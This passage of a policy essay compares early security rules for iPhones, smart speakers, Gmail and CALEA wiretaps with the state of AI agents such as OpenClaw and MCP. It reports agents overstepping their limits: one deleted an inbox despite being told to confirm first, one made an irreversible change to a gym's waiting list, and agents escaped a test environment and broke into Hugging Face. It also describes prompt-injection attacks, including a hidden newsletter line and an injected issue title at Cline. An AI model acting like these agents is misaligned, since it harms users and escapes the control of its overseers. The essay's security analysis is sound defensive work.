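The evidence on security still favours the rules. Adrienne Felt and colleagues catalogued 46 malicious phone programs that spread between 2009 and 2011. Only four were for the iPhone, and all four infected phones whose owners had removed Apple's software restrictions. Google reported that in 2018 harmful apps were on 0.08% of Android devices that installed apps only from its store and on 0.68% of those that also installed apps from elsewhere. Google had an interest in that result, and people who install apps from unofficial sites probably take more risks, so the store's checks may explain only part of the eightfold difference.

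The Mac and the iPhone offer a rough comparison between setting rules late and setting them early. When Apple tightened the rules for Mac software in 2012, people had been installing Mac programs from anywhere for almost three decades, so Apple could only make unsigned programs harder to open. It could impose stricter rules on the iPhone because there were no existing apps to break. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, testified in the Epic case that the Mac had an unacceptable amount of malware, but the judge suspected him of stretching the truth because Apple had not made this argument before the trial.

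The rules also made Apple the only seller of iPhone apps, and it took up to 30% of the price. Since March 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, has forced Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU. Apple warned that this would expose users to malware and fraud. For apps sold in other stores, it kept the signature and the sandbox but replaced full review with a lighter check. In 2025 a pornography app that Apple would never have listed reached European iPhones through another store, and Apple objected. Apple's review had always enforced its taste and commercial interests along with security, and the EU's demand separated the security checks from the rest.

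The rules therefore pass all three tests, though review is looser in Europe. They have never been completely effective, as the UltraMob spyware in Apple's own store showed.

### The wake word and the mute switch

The Echo had both protections when it went on general sale in July 2015, four and a half years before a quarter of Americans owned a smart speaker. The mute button cuts off the microphones. Barnes, who gained control of the Echo's software in 2017, noted that the button worked through the wiring, so a program like his could not override it.

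Amazon had its own financial reasons to detect the wake word on the device. Uncompressed speech of ordinary quality takes up about 32 kilobytes a second, or 2.8 gigabytes a day. If all 600 million Alexa devices streamed continuously, Amazon would receive about 1.7 billion gigabytes a day. Compression could cut that by a factor of ten or more, but Amazon would still have to pay to process audio of silence and television.

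Every major speaker maker has adopted the wake word, although no law requires it. But when Daniel Dubois and colleagues played more than a hundred hours of television dialogue to several speakers, they reported in 2020, the devices woke by mistake between about 1.5 and 19 times a day, depending on the model. Makers can also add other ways to start a recording. In 2017 a reviewer found that his Google Home Mini was recording thousands of times a day because a faulty touch panel registered presses that nobody had made. Google sent every unit an update that disabled recording from the panel.

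The mute switch has a weaker record. In a 2018 study of 17 smart speaker owners and 17 non-owners, Josephine Lau and colleagues found that the owners rarely used it. New speaker makers don't have to include a mute switch, and Apple's HomePod came out that year without one. The wake word is also only a custom among speaker makers, and in 2025 Amazon bought Bee, whose wristband listens through the day without waiting for one.

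### The Gmail protest

Gmail came with a gigabyte of free storage, which Google paid for with advertisements chosen by scanning messages. Within a week of the launch in April 2004, privacy groups had asked Google to suspend the service. They especially objected that people who wrote to a Gmail address had never agreed to the scanning.

California state senator Liz Figueroa then introduced SB 1822. She first proposed requiring consent before a provider scanned mail. The version that the state Senate passed in May was much milder. It would have let Google scan messages to place advertisements, the practice that had started the protest, but not keep the information it extracted or show it to a person. The bill died in the state Assembly, so it fails the first test.

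In June 2017, more than 13 years after Gmail's launch, Google announced that it would stop using the content of consumer mail to personalise advertisements. It was selling businesses a paid version in which it did not scan mail for advertising, and said that customers had confused the two. Google had also faced years of lawsuits, and in 2013 Microsoft had run advertisements attacking the scanning. The protest may have helped by making the practice notorious, but the commercial reasons are enough to explain the timing.

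Google's decision applied only to Google. In 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that Yahoo's owner was still analysing more than 200 million mailboxes for advertisers. SB 1822 would have covered both companies, at least for their customers in California. That wider coverage is the main argument for passing a law rather than relying on a company to change its own policy.

### The email law of 1986

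Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, for people who collected their email by telephone line and kept it on their own computers. Storage was expensive, and Congress treated mail left with a provider for 180 days as abandoned, as Reason explained. Police need a warrant to make a provider hand over newer unopened mail, and a judge must find probable cause of a crime to issue one. For older messages, the law lets police use a subpoena, which they can often issue without a judge.

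Free storage made it normal to keep old email, which had been the exception. If someone has received mail at a steady rate for ten years and kept it all, about 95% of it is more than 180 days old. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, call the rules "the mullet of surveillance law" and want Congress to replace them with a single warrant requirement.

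The courts have already made the rule less harmful. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Warshak* that the government could not constitutionally compel a provider to hand over email without a warrant. Investigators had obtained about 27,000 messages from a seller of dietary supplements. Although the search was unconstitutional, the court let prosecutors use the messages because the investigators had relied on the 1986 law in good faith. The decision binds courts in only four states, but the big providers now insist on a warrant everywhere.

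McCutcheon (2024) describes a decade of failed attempts in Congress to reform the act, including versions of the Email Privacy Act from 2013, 2016, 2017 and 2020. The House passed the 2016 version by 419 votes to 0, but the Senate never voted on it. One obstacle was that civil agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission cannot get criminal warrants and wanted to keep access to email held by providers. The Justice Department told Congress in 2013 that there was no principled reason to treat email differently after 180 days.

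Lawmakers introduced another version of the *Email Privacy Act* (2026) in the House in May 2026, according to the U.S. Congress's official record of the bill. In *Lee Cosponsors Bipartisan Email Privacy Act to Protect Americans from Warrantless Searches* (2026), Senator Mike Lee's office was still calling in June for an end to the "outdated 180-day rule".

The rule passes the first two tests because it is still law and covers every new provider. It fails the third because the abandoned mail it was meant for hardly exists any more. The rest of the act has lasted better, since it also generally bars providers from voluntarily sharing customers' messages.

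### Building phone networks for wiretaps

Until the 1990s, police with a court order could tap a telephone by attaching clips to its line at the exchange. Call forwarding, digital switches and mobile phones made that method obsolete. The FBI asked Congress for help in 1992 without success, but in October 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (Landau, 2024) reports that 9% of Americans used a mobile phone at the time.

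CALEA required carriers to build their networks so that an authorised tap would work, but it gave police no new authority to listen. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, a carrier must be able to isolate one customer's communications, identify whom that customer calls, and deliver both to the police without alerting the customer or compromising anyone else's privacy. The government could pay for changes to equipment installed by the start of 1995, and carriers had to pay for anything newer.

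Even this early mandate involved retrofitting old switches. Congress authorised $500 million for the work, well below its cost, and the parties went to court. The original deadline was October 1998, but the FBI, the carriers and privacy groups could not agree on what the equipment should do. The FBI wanted eleven capabilities beyond the industry's standard and got six. The FCC moved the deadline to June 2000 and then to June 2002, nearly eight years after the law passed.

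The FCC later extended CALEA to technologies that Congress had left out. The law's definition of a carrier excludes "information services", and the FBI's director had assured Congress that the law would not reach the internet. But it also let the FCC include any service that replaced a substantial part of local telephone service. In 2005 the FCC used that clause to cover broadband and internet calls that connect to the phone network. A court upheld the decision by two votes to one, and providers had to comply by May 2007. The email law had no such clause, so only Congress or the courts could adapt it.

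Experts warned about security from the start. In 1994 David Farber, a computer scientist, told Congress that rewriting the phone system's software could make it less reliable. The FBI director, Louis Freeh, called experts' security fears "unfounded and misplaced", according to a letter by Senator Ron Wyden quoted in Techdirt's *Wyden*. In 2011 Landau, a security researcher, asked FCC staff whether they checked how an attacker might abuse the wiretap functions, and they said they had never thought about it. That year a former National Security Agency official told her that the agency had found security problems in every switch with these functions that it tested.

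An attack of this kind had already happened in Greece, where intruders planted software on a phone switch and used its wiretap functions to listen to about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister, for ten months. Those functions followed European specifications modelled on CALEA.

In autumn 2024 it became public that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had broken into American carriers. The hackers took records of whom customers called, and when and where, and in some cases intercepted calls and texts. They focused on about 150 prominent people, according to The Record's *FCC spikes Biden-era cyber regulations prompted by Salt Typhoon telecom breaches* (2025). The FBI and CISA confirmed in a joint statement that the hackers had also copied some information covered by court-ordered police requests. Landau wrote that wiretap orders would reveal to China which of its agents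 the United States had discovered.

CALEA deserves less of the blame for the intrusions than some critics suggest. It probably did little to help the hackers get in, though it probably considerably increased what they could do once inside. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) attributes the intrusions to publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, which hackers could have used to steal call records even if CALEA had never existed. But Nextgov's *FCC votes to reverse telecom security rulemaking issued under Biden* (2025) reports that the intruders used the wiretap systems to target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign.

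Matt Blaze, a computer scientist who has studied wiretap systems for decades, told Congress in April 2025 that something like Salt Typhoon "was inevitable" (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *Arguing Against CALEA*). He argued that CALEA's requirements had barely changed while the networks around them had, so breaking into a carrier now resembled any other computer intrusion. At minimum, he called for continuing security tests and wiretap functions that stay off until a carrier needs them (quoted in Muffett, 2025, *Matt Blaze*). The Greek case suggests that keeping the functions off would offer limited protection, because a software switch gives less assurance than a button that physically disconnects a wire. The carrier there had not been using the wiretap functions, and the intruders' software switched them on.

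CALEA's provision on encryption has held up well. Carriers don't have to decrypt messages if they don't hold the keys, so the law did not prevent end-to-end encryption. After Salt Typhoon, American officials advised people to use encrypted messaging.

### The security ruling that lasted ten months

Section 105 of CALEA requires a carrier to ensure that any interception "effected within its switching premises" has lawful authorisation. On 15 January 2025, five days before a change of president, the FCC ruled that this provision obliged carriers to keep intruders out. It said a carrier would probably break the law by neglecting basic precautions such as changing default passwords, requiring a second proof of identity at login and fixing known flaws. The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC also proposed requiring communications companies to maintain security plans and certify them every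 year.

Three industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling in February, and its new Republican majority withdrew it on 20 November by two votes to one. The majority argued that a law about wiretaps in one part of a network could not regulate how carriers manage the rest of it. It also called the requirements vague and inflexible, and pointed to steps carriers had voluntarily agreed to take, such as faster patching and closer monitoring.

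Gomez (2025) dissented in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*. She read section 105 as a clear duty to secure the network and wrote that "collaboration is not a substitute for obligation". She had proposed refining the ruling through public consultation, but her colleagues declined. Senator Maria Cantwell had asked AT&T and Verizon in June for proof that they had removed the intruders but received none, according to her letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025).

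The majority can reasonably argue that the phrase "within its switching premises" limits how far the duty extends. That argument is weaker against a duty to secure the wiretap systems themselves, which the hackers also reached. The earlier commission had a practical reason to read the duty broadly, because an attacker can enter through an office computer and work towards those systems.

Congress has not filled the gap with mandatory standards. A report commissioned by CISA warned in June 2022 that anyone in the world could readily compromise American phone networks, and the agency kept it from the public for four years, according to Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*. Wyden argues that publication in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose mandatory standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon intrusions. That seems optimistic, because the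 report covered weaknesses in SS7, an old protocol that carriers use to exchange call information, and former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 only for reconnaissance. The intrusions did not lead to a mandate either. A bill introduced in September 2026, nearly two years after the public learned of the intrusions, would create a working group to write voluntary practices within 18 months, according to Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*.

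Like the carriers, the FBI has struggled to protect wiretap data. In February 2026 it detected an intrusion into one of its own networks that supports wiretaps. Greig reported in *FBI investigating 'suspicious activities' on agency network following February incident* that the intruders allegedly came in through an internet provider that served the bureau. The FBI later classed the intrusion as a "major incident" and suspected Chinese hackers, according to International Business Times UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations* (2026).

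### Twelve measures sorted

The table also includes early measures from the other cases. It leaves out Google's 2017 change and the FCC's 2025 ruling because both came long after mass adoption.

| Measure | When it came | Still in force? | Binds newcomers? | Does its job? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone app rules, 2008 | Under 10% of Americans had a smartphone | Yes, looser in the EU | Yes | Mostly | Lasted and helped |
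| On-device wake word, 2015 | At launch | Yes | By custom | Mostly | Lasted and helped |
| Mute switch, 2015 | At launch | On most speakers | No | Yes, when people use it | Lasted in part and helped a little |
| X.509 certificates, 1988 | Before the web | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted and helped |
| Australia's Huawei exclusions, 2012 and 2018 | Early in construction; before 5G | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted and helped |
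| SMTP without sender checks, 1982 | A few hundred computers online | Yes | Yes | Yes, it delivers mail | Lasted and did harm |
| 180-day email rule, 1986 | Before most people had email | Yes | Yes | No | Lasted and did harm, though it fails the third test |
| CALEA, 1994 | 9% used mobile phones | Yes | Yes, by extension | Yes, for the police | Lasted and did harm |
| OSI mandates, 1980s | Before the web | No | No | No | Lapsed |
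| SB 1822, 2004 | Weeks after Gmail's launch | Never became law | No | No | Lapsed |
| Android's install-time permissions, 2008 | Under 10% of Americans had a smartphone | No | No | Hardly | Replaced in 2015 |
| Britain's Huawei evaluation centre, 2010 | Four years into installation | Overtaken by the removal order | No | It found flaws but could not get them fixed | Replaced from 2020 |

Some verdicts are debatable, since SMTP's openness also makes it easier to change providers, and Australia may have paid higher prices for its equipment.

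### What the lasting measures share

Building a measure into a product probably makes it last when other things come to depend on it. Thousands of mail servers relied on SMTP, whereas Google could redesign Android's first permission screen and give developers time to adjust, and it replaced the screen after seven years. This kind of lock-in preserves bad designs as readily as good ones. The iPhone's sandbox and the wake word fit a simpler explanation, that built-in measures last because the user can't forget them and the next government can't repeal them. But Android's permission screen was also built in, and Australia's exclusions have held even though they are only a government decision.

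Apple's rules bind each new app because Apple controls a chokepoint, a point that every app has to pass through. But the wake word has lasted without anyone enforcing it, and the British government controlled a chokepoint, the evaluation centre, yet couldn't make Huawei fix its software. A company that controls a protection alone can also end it quickly. Amazon introduced on-device speech processing by itself and withdrew it with two weeks' notice.

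The amount of effort a measure requires from users is a better guide to whether it helps than to whether it lasts. The iPhone's signature check and the wake word protect people who do nothing. Android's permission list required attention just when people wanted to install an app, and most of them ignored it. Most makers still include a mute switch, even though it takes a deliberate press and few owners bother, because the button costs little. CALEA requires no effort from phone users, but that did not make it safe.

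Several of the rules that lasted served the interests of the company that made them. Apple earned commissions from the store that enforced its rules, and the wake word saved Amazon money. When Google's interests changed, it stopped scanning email for advertisements without a law requiring it. The exceptions are CALEA, which carriers resisted, and Australia's exclusions, which forced operators to find other suppliers. Laws or government orders kept both in place.

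A broader version of the last explanation covers more of the table. Measures lasted when somebody who could defend them also gained from them, whether that was Apple, the FBI or Australia's intelligence agencies. The FCC's security ruling mainly benefited phone customers, who are numerous and unorganised, while the carriers that bore the cost had three associations to argue for them. The OSI mandates don't fit even this broader explanation, since they had the support of governments and IBM but disappeared because the technology was hard to make work. The explanation is also too easy to satisfy, because anyone who looks for a beneficiary after a rule has survived will usually find one.

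Twelve measures are too few to settle the question, and they are not a random sample. They come mostly from the United States and from technologies with well-known security trouble. Rules that failed unnoticed are hard to find, so the table probably understates how many lapse. In a group this small, changing even one verdict also matters. For example, someone could argue that Britain's evaluation centre succeeded, because its inspectors documented the defects that made Huawei hard to defend.

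The same problem affects any estimate of *q*. SB 1822 never took effect, which leaves eleven measures. Three of them did harm (27%), and counting the three that lapsed or were replaced brings the total to six (55%). In the earlier invented example, early action and waiting do equally well when *q* is 50%, so the choice between them would depend on how one classified the OSI mandates, a permission screen and an inspection centre.

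## AI agents: how closely they resemble the earlier technologies

The older technologies are a guide to AI agents only where agents share the features that made those technologies hard to repair. Agents have some resemblance to them because an agent usually runs on an ordinary computer or phone, reads a cloud mailbox and works through existing accounts, but agents also do things that no phone or mailbox did by itself.

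### What an agent needs to be useful

A chatbot only answers its user, while an agent works in a loop:

1. The user sets a goal, such as moving a dentist's appointment to next week.
2. The agent's software sends the goal to a language model, with a list of tools the model may use, such as reading mail or changing a calendar.
3. The model replies with a request to use one of the tools.
4. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model sees.
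5. The model asks for another tool or reports that it has finished.

To move a clinic appointment, an agent has to read the user's calendar, find the clinic's address in old mail and send a message in the user's name. Without that access it could only give advice. But the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, states that an agent's permissions directly determine how much risk it introduces.

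An agent with this access can do harm even when nobody attacks it. In August 2026 an AI assistant booked classes at an Australian gym further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI safety work at Meta, told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting Yue's inbox anyway. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer it was on, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

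### Prompt injection

Suppose Maria's agent reads her mail and keeps her shopping list. A bakery sends her a newsletter with a line at the bottom, in white text on a white background, instructing any AI that reads it to put rye bread at the top of the list. Maria can't see the line, but the agent reads the text without its colours. If the model treats the line as an instruction to follow, it adds rye bread to her list. A thief could use the same trick to ask for her bank statements.

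This attack, called a prompt injection, works because the newsletter enters the same stream of text as Maria's request (step 4 above). Developers train models to give the user's words more weight, but a model can still obey the wrong text.

Older software had a similar flaw. Many websites used to pass whatever a visitor typed into a form straight to a database, which would run any commands hidden in the text. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treated the text as a command. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate commands from other text for a language model.

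Filters that catch most injections help less than their success rate suggests. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With 500 emails, the chance is above 99%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and a provider may notice the emails and block the sender. An attacker without the secret key cannot get past the phone's signature check by trying repeatedly.

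In June 2025 Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, described a more dependable defence. Data theft becomes easy when an agent has access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out, a combination Willison called the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. But an assistant that reads and answers mail has all three, because a mailbox is private, strangers write to it, and answering means sending. The defence also covers only theft, so an agent that can't send anything out may still follow an emailed instruction to delete files.

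Attackers have used the method outside the laboratory. On 28 January 2026 somebody filed a problem report with the developers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, who used an agent to sort such reports. The report's title contained an instruction to install a particular package. The attacker then exploited several other flaws to get a malicious package into Cline's official update, according to the security firm grith.ai, quoted by Krebs on Security. Thousands of computers ended up with an agent their owners had not chosen to install.

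### How widely people use agents

Official figures on how many people use agents seem to be lacking, so the best evidence is indirect. Bucknall and colleagues cite a February 2026 count of more than 70,000 possible MCP servers, small programs that offer tools to agents. Anthropic had released the MCP protocol about 15 months earlier. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers.

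The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Connecting a computer to the internet in the 1980s took an expensive machine and usually a university or government department, whereas one programmer can write an MCP server in an afternoon, and nobody may ever use it.

Figures for particular products are more direct, but they cover very different things. Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, had more than two million weekly users by March 2026. Amazon's Alexa+ is also an agent, since it can order a taxi, and Amazon switched many customers to it automatically. Agents may already reach a substantial share of Americans if everyone who talks to Alexa+ counts as a user, but the share is probably small if only people who give an agent access to their mail and files count. Bucknall and colleagues describe the people using agent protocols as still highly technical, and are unsure whether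 the wider public will adopt them.

The main evidence about businesses is a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026). The survey was apparently run by Illumio, which sells tools for limiting what software can reach and so gains if companies worry about AI security. Of those surveyed, 70% said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. The more convincing result is that 84% said they could see how AI systems gain access to their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

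### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the agent now called OpenClaw on 24 November 2025. It is free, open-source software that runs on the owner's computer, relies on a language model from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, and takes orders through chat apps. According to Krebs on Security, it is most useful when it has "complete access to your digital life". Interest rose sharply in late January 2026, and by 2 March about 247,000 accounts had starred it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Starring takes one click, so the count measures attention better than use.

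By default, OpenClaw's control page accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and the documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for access from elsewhere. Many owners instead opened the page to the whole internet. *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 21,639 such installations on 31 January. Most still required an access token, so far fewer were open to anyone who found them.

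Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, found hundreds of AI agent installations whose settings anyone could read, including the keys to every connected account. An intruder could collect months of private messages and change what the owner saw, for example by filtering out a warning.

The token did not protect everyone else either. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, which took a server address from a web link and connected to it without asking the owner. An attacker who set up that server could obtain the owner's token, take control of the agent and run any program on the computer.

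Attackers could also get in through add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills. Researchers at Cisco tested one called "What Would Elon Do?" and found nine security problems, two of them critical. The skill silently sent data to an outside server and contained a prompt injection meant to get around the agent's safety rules. Somebody had pushed it to the top of the public add-on store. OpenClaw's store was closer to the early Android store, where users had to protect themselves, than to Apple's, which reviewed iPhone apps from the day it opened.

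Researchers reported flaws in OpenClaw faster than the project could fix them. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April.

| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |

The second wave of advisories arrived while developers were still merging fixes for the first. The high count partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws, and the daily rate had more than halved by spring, so the numbers don't show that the software was getting worse. About half the advisories concerned two components, the gateway that connects all the others and the part that takes in chat messages. The problems are easier to work on than they would be if they were spread evenly.

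The project fixed the token flaw and many others, but it is harder to tell how much the repairs achieved. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats later estimates of about 500,000 installations exposed to the internet, more than 15,000 of which had known flaws that let an intruder take control. These estimates may rest on different methods from the Censys count, so they don't establish a particular growth rate. If they are roughly right, a stranger could have taken over about 3% of the exposed installations, at least some of them because their owners had not installed a fix.

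Version 2.0 of OpenClaw, released on 30 August, was easier to install, which made it available to people who couldn't use a command line. One of the project's maintainers had said that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous" for them, and the new version's defaults were still not safe for these users. The Register, a technology news site, found that it still stored passwords and keys unencrypted, and that owners had to switch on the sandbox that contains untrusted code.

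### The official response

The US government was asking about the security of AI agents before OpenClaw became popular, and published a request for information on 8 January 2026. In February the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. By October the initiative had supported a concept paper on how agents should prove their identity, but none of these steps is binding.

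In the joint guidance released on 1 May, CISA (2026) and its partners told organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. Someone who followed this strictly would not connect an agent to a mailbox, so the guidance conflicts with the main use that OpenClaw's owners have for it. There is no penalty for ignoring the guidance.

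In March 2026 China became the first government in this record to restrict an agent, when it moved to stop state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks from running OpenClaw on office computers. The restriction applies to the agent's operators but not its maker, as did the 2024 American order that set rules for government mailboxes. At the same time, some Chinese local governments were announcing support for an OpenClaw industry.

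British regulators have relied on existing laws. In October the data protection regulator warned that companies remain responsible for personal data when AI acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). On 16 November it and three other regulators wrote to ministers that several personal agents were about to launch and that some developers had not approached them early. According to a secondhand account, KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, the letter contains no new rule, and firms must meet their existing obligations before launch. Ministers received this warning sooner than the one about Huawei.

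The European Union has the strongest powers. Its duties for makers of general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, with an evaluation unit of 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies on 1 September. The first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, could open in December or January, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), which repeats a Bloomberg report. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

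The White House's task force on advanced AI said on 9 October that reporting and repairing incidents was "not optional" for AI companies. Anthropic had just disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, none of which the department processed. The task force's statement named no penalties (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*), so it is doubtful that the requirement is binding.

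### The review lag so far

The lag for phones and speakers is counted from when a quarter of the population was using them. Nobody can say when, or whether, agents reached that level, so their lag can't be calculated the same way. The best-dated adoption figure for agents is the count of 70,000 possible MCP servers in February 2026, which measures what developers built, not how many people used it.

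| Review counted | Date | Months after February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | −6 |
| China's limits on OpenClaw in state offices and banks | March 2026 | 1 |
| EU powers to enforce the duties | August 2026 | 6 |
| White House demand for incident reports | October 2026 | 8 |
| An order against a company over an agent | None known by early December 2026 | 10 and rising |

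The last row is the closest match to the orders against HTC and Amazon. Even so, ten months is short compared with two and a half years for smartphones, three and a half for speakers and nearly sixteen for telecom equipment. On this evidence, governments are moving faster than before, though the comparison slightly overstates their speed because the earlier lags are complete and the one for AI agents is still growing.

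A faster review may still miss the problem that matters most to an ordinary user, which is prompt injection. A mail assistant that obeys a stranger's email is an example. The European cases would concern a different serious problem, models that escaped from their makers' tests. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* recounts that OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that other laboratories then reported similar behaviour. The earlier orders against HTC and Amazon also left out the best-known attacks on phones and speakers. If the pattern repeats, an agent maker could be fined within the year while prompt injection remains unsolved.

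### Where the comparison holds

Defaults seem to matter as much for agents as they did for phones. OpenClaw's sandbox protects only owners who switch it on, and Android's experience with permission lists suggests that most won't. Companies behave in much the same way. In the Illumio survey, most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can reach matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only a quarter named an explicit list of permitted actions among their two main controls, making it the least chosen option. More relied on instructions built into the AI, the kind of control that failed to save Yue's inbox, whereas permissions enforced by the operating system hold even when the model misbehaves.

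Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio said organisations give new agents broad access because it is hard to decide in advance what an agent should be allowed to do. They plan to tighten access once they understand the agent, "but that day rarely comes". Temporary settings become permanent this way even when organisations know the risk.

**Network effects** work much as they did for email. Tool makers gain from supporting the protocol most agents use, and agent makers gain from supporting the one most tools use. Bucknall and colleagues argue that moving to a safer version later would therefore be a coordination problem, as it was for the internet.

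Agents have, if anything, more **access to private life** than the earlier technologies did. A flaw in a phone app might expose the address book, and a stolen mailbox password exposes the mail. An agent may have access to the mailbox, calendar, files and several chat apps, so one break-in can open all of them. This resembles the theft of Microsoft's signing key, but for one person's accounts. Agents also affect people who never agreed to their use, such as the customer who was not using an agent but lost a place on the gym's waiting list. People who wrote to a Gmail address in 2004 or visited a home with an Echo were in a similar position.

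### Where it breaks down

Warnings came earlier for AI agents than for any of the older consumer products. Researchers first broke into the iPhone three weeks after its release. By contrast, people had been discussing prompt injection for more than two years when Anthropic released MCP, and Willison warned about the trifecta five months before OpenClaw appeared. Collingridge's control dilemma fits this case poorly because it assumes that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early on.

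The warnings did little to slow adoption, however. In February 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, compared OpenClaw to a virus, but by May Microsoft was testing a product based on it. O'Reilly, whose findings were among the most alarming, expected the economics of agents to make wide adoption "inevitable regardless of the security tradeoffs". Smart speakers also spread despite warnings, so this difference is smaller than it looks.

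Models change much faster than phones or mobile networks. AI companies replace their models within months, and an agent can often switch to the new one without its owner buying anything, so a model that resists injection better could spread quickly. But Bucknall and colleagues note that this turnover also keeps changing how an agent can fail. People fall for much the same frauds from one decade to the next, while a company may learn little about this autumn's model by testing last spring's. An agent's accounts, permissions and add-ons also stay in place when its model changes.

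Most of the damage from insecure phones and mailboxes came from information reaching the wrong people. An AI agent can also delete data, make purchases, cancel services and submit applications. Some of these actions are easier to reverse than a leak, since a bank can refund a payment, but others are permanent. A later security update does not undo either kind, so limits on what an agent may do without asking matter more than they did for phones.

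The largest difference is that prompt injection has no complete fix yet. Securing phones and email after they had spread was slow, but it mostly relied on techniques that engineers already understood, such as digital signatures and public-key encryption. The hard part was getting people to adopt them.

This weakens the usual case for acting early. In the earlier invented example, waiting cost 60 on average and acting early cost 40, assuming that a well-aimed measure prevents all the harm. If it prevents only half, the expected cost of acting early rises to 20 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 30 = 62.5, slightly more than waiting. Acting early has the lower expected cost only if the measure prevents more than about 56% of the harm. But waiting is also worse than the example assumes if no repair arrives later. Parson's argument that controls catch up depends on engineers finding better remedies, and here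 they may not.

Prompt injection may become tolerable without a complete fix, as email spam did through filters, sender checks and pressure from large providers. If one injection in ten thousand succeeds, an agent might be acceptable for shopping lists but not for bank transfers. On that view, the agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks makes sense, although few people who want an agent to handle most of their affairs will follow it.

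Finally, nobody can recall a self-hosted agent. Amazon could change every Echo, and Microsoft cancelled its stolen key for all its customers at once. OpenClaw's developers can publish a fix, but they can't make owners install it, and the licence lets anyone modify and redistribute the code. By March 2026 people had made about 47,700 copies on GitHub, many of them probably idle. Small mail servers and unpatched Android phones had the same problem. Agents that a company runs on its own servers, such as Alexa+, don't, because the company can change them overnight, for better or worse.

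## AI agents: which parts can still be changed

An AI agent depends on several parts that different people control, and the parts become hard to change for different reasons. There is therefore no single date after which it is too late to make agents safer.

### The connection standard

The first version of MCP, released in November 2024, had no login rules, since developers mostly ran tool servers on their own computers. In March 2025 the standard gained an optional login for servers reached over the internet. It recommended a method called dynamic client registration:

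1. The user's agent software contacts a server it has never dealt with and registers itself, giving a name and a return address.
2. The server shows the user a page that asks whether to allow access.
3. If the user agrees, the server sends a one-time code to the return address, and the software exchanges the code for access to the account.

Nobody has to approve a registration, so an attacker can register a program under a familiar name with their own return address, then send the victim a link to the approval page. If the server accepts any return address and the victim approves, the attacker gets the authorization code.

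*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 working MCP servers on the internet, about 41% of which had no login. Most of the servers without a login that the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one gave strangers access to more than 5,000 customer records. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used dynamic client registration, and 96.6% had a flaw in it. The rate among all such servers may be lower, because the researchers could not test 316 others behind strict company access controls.

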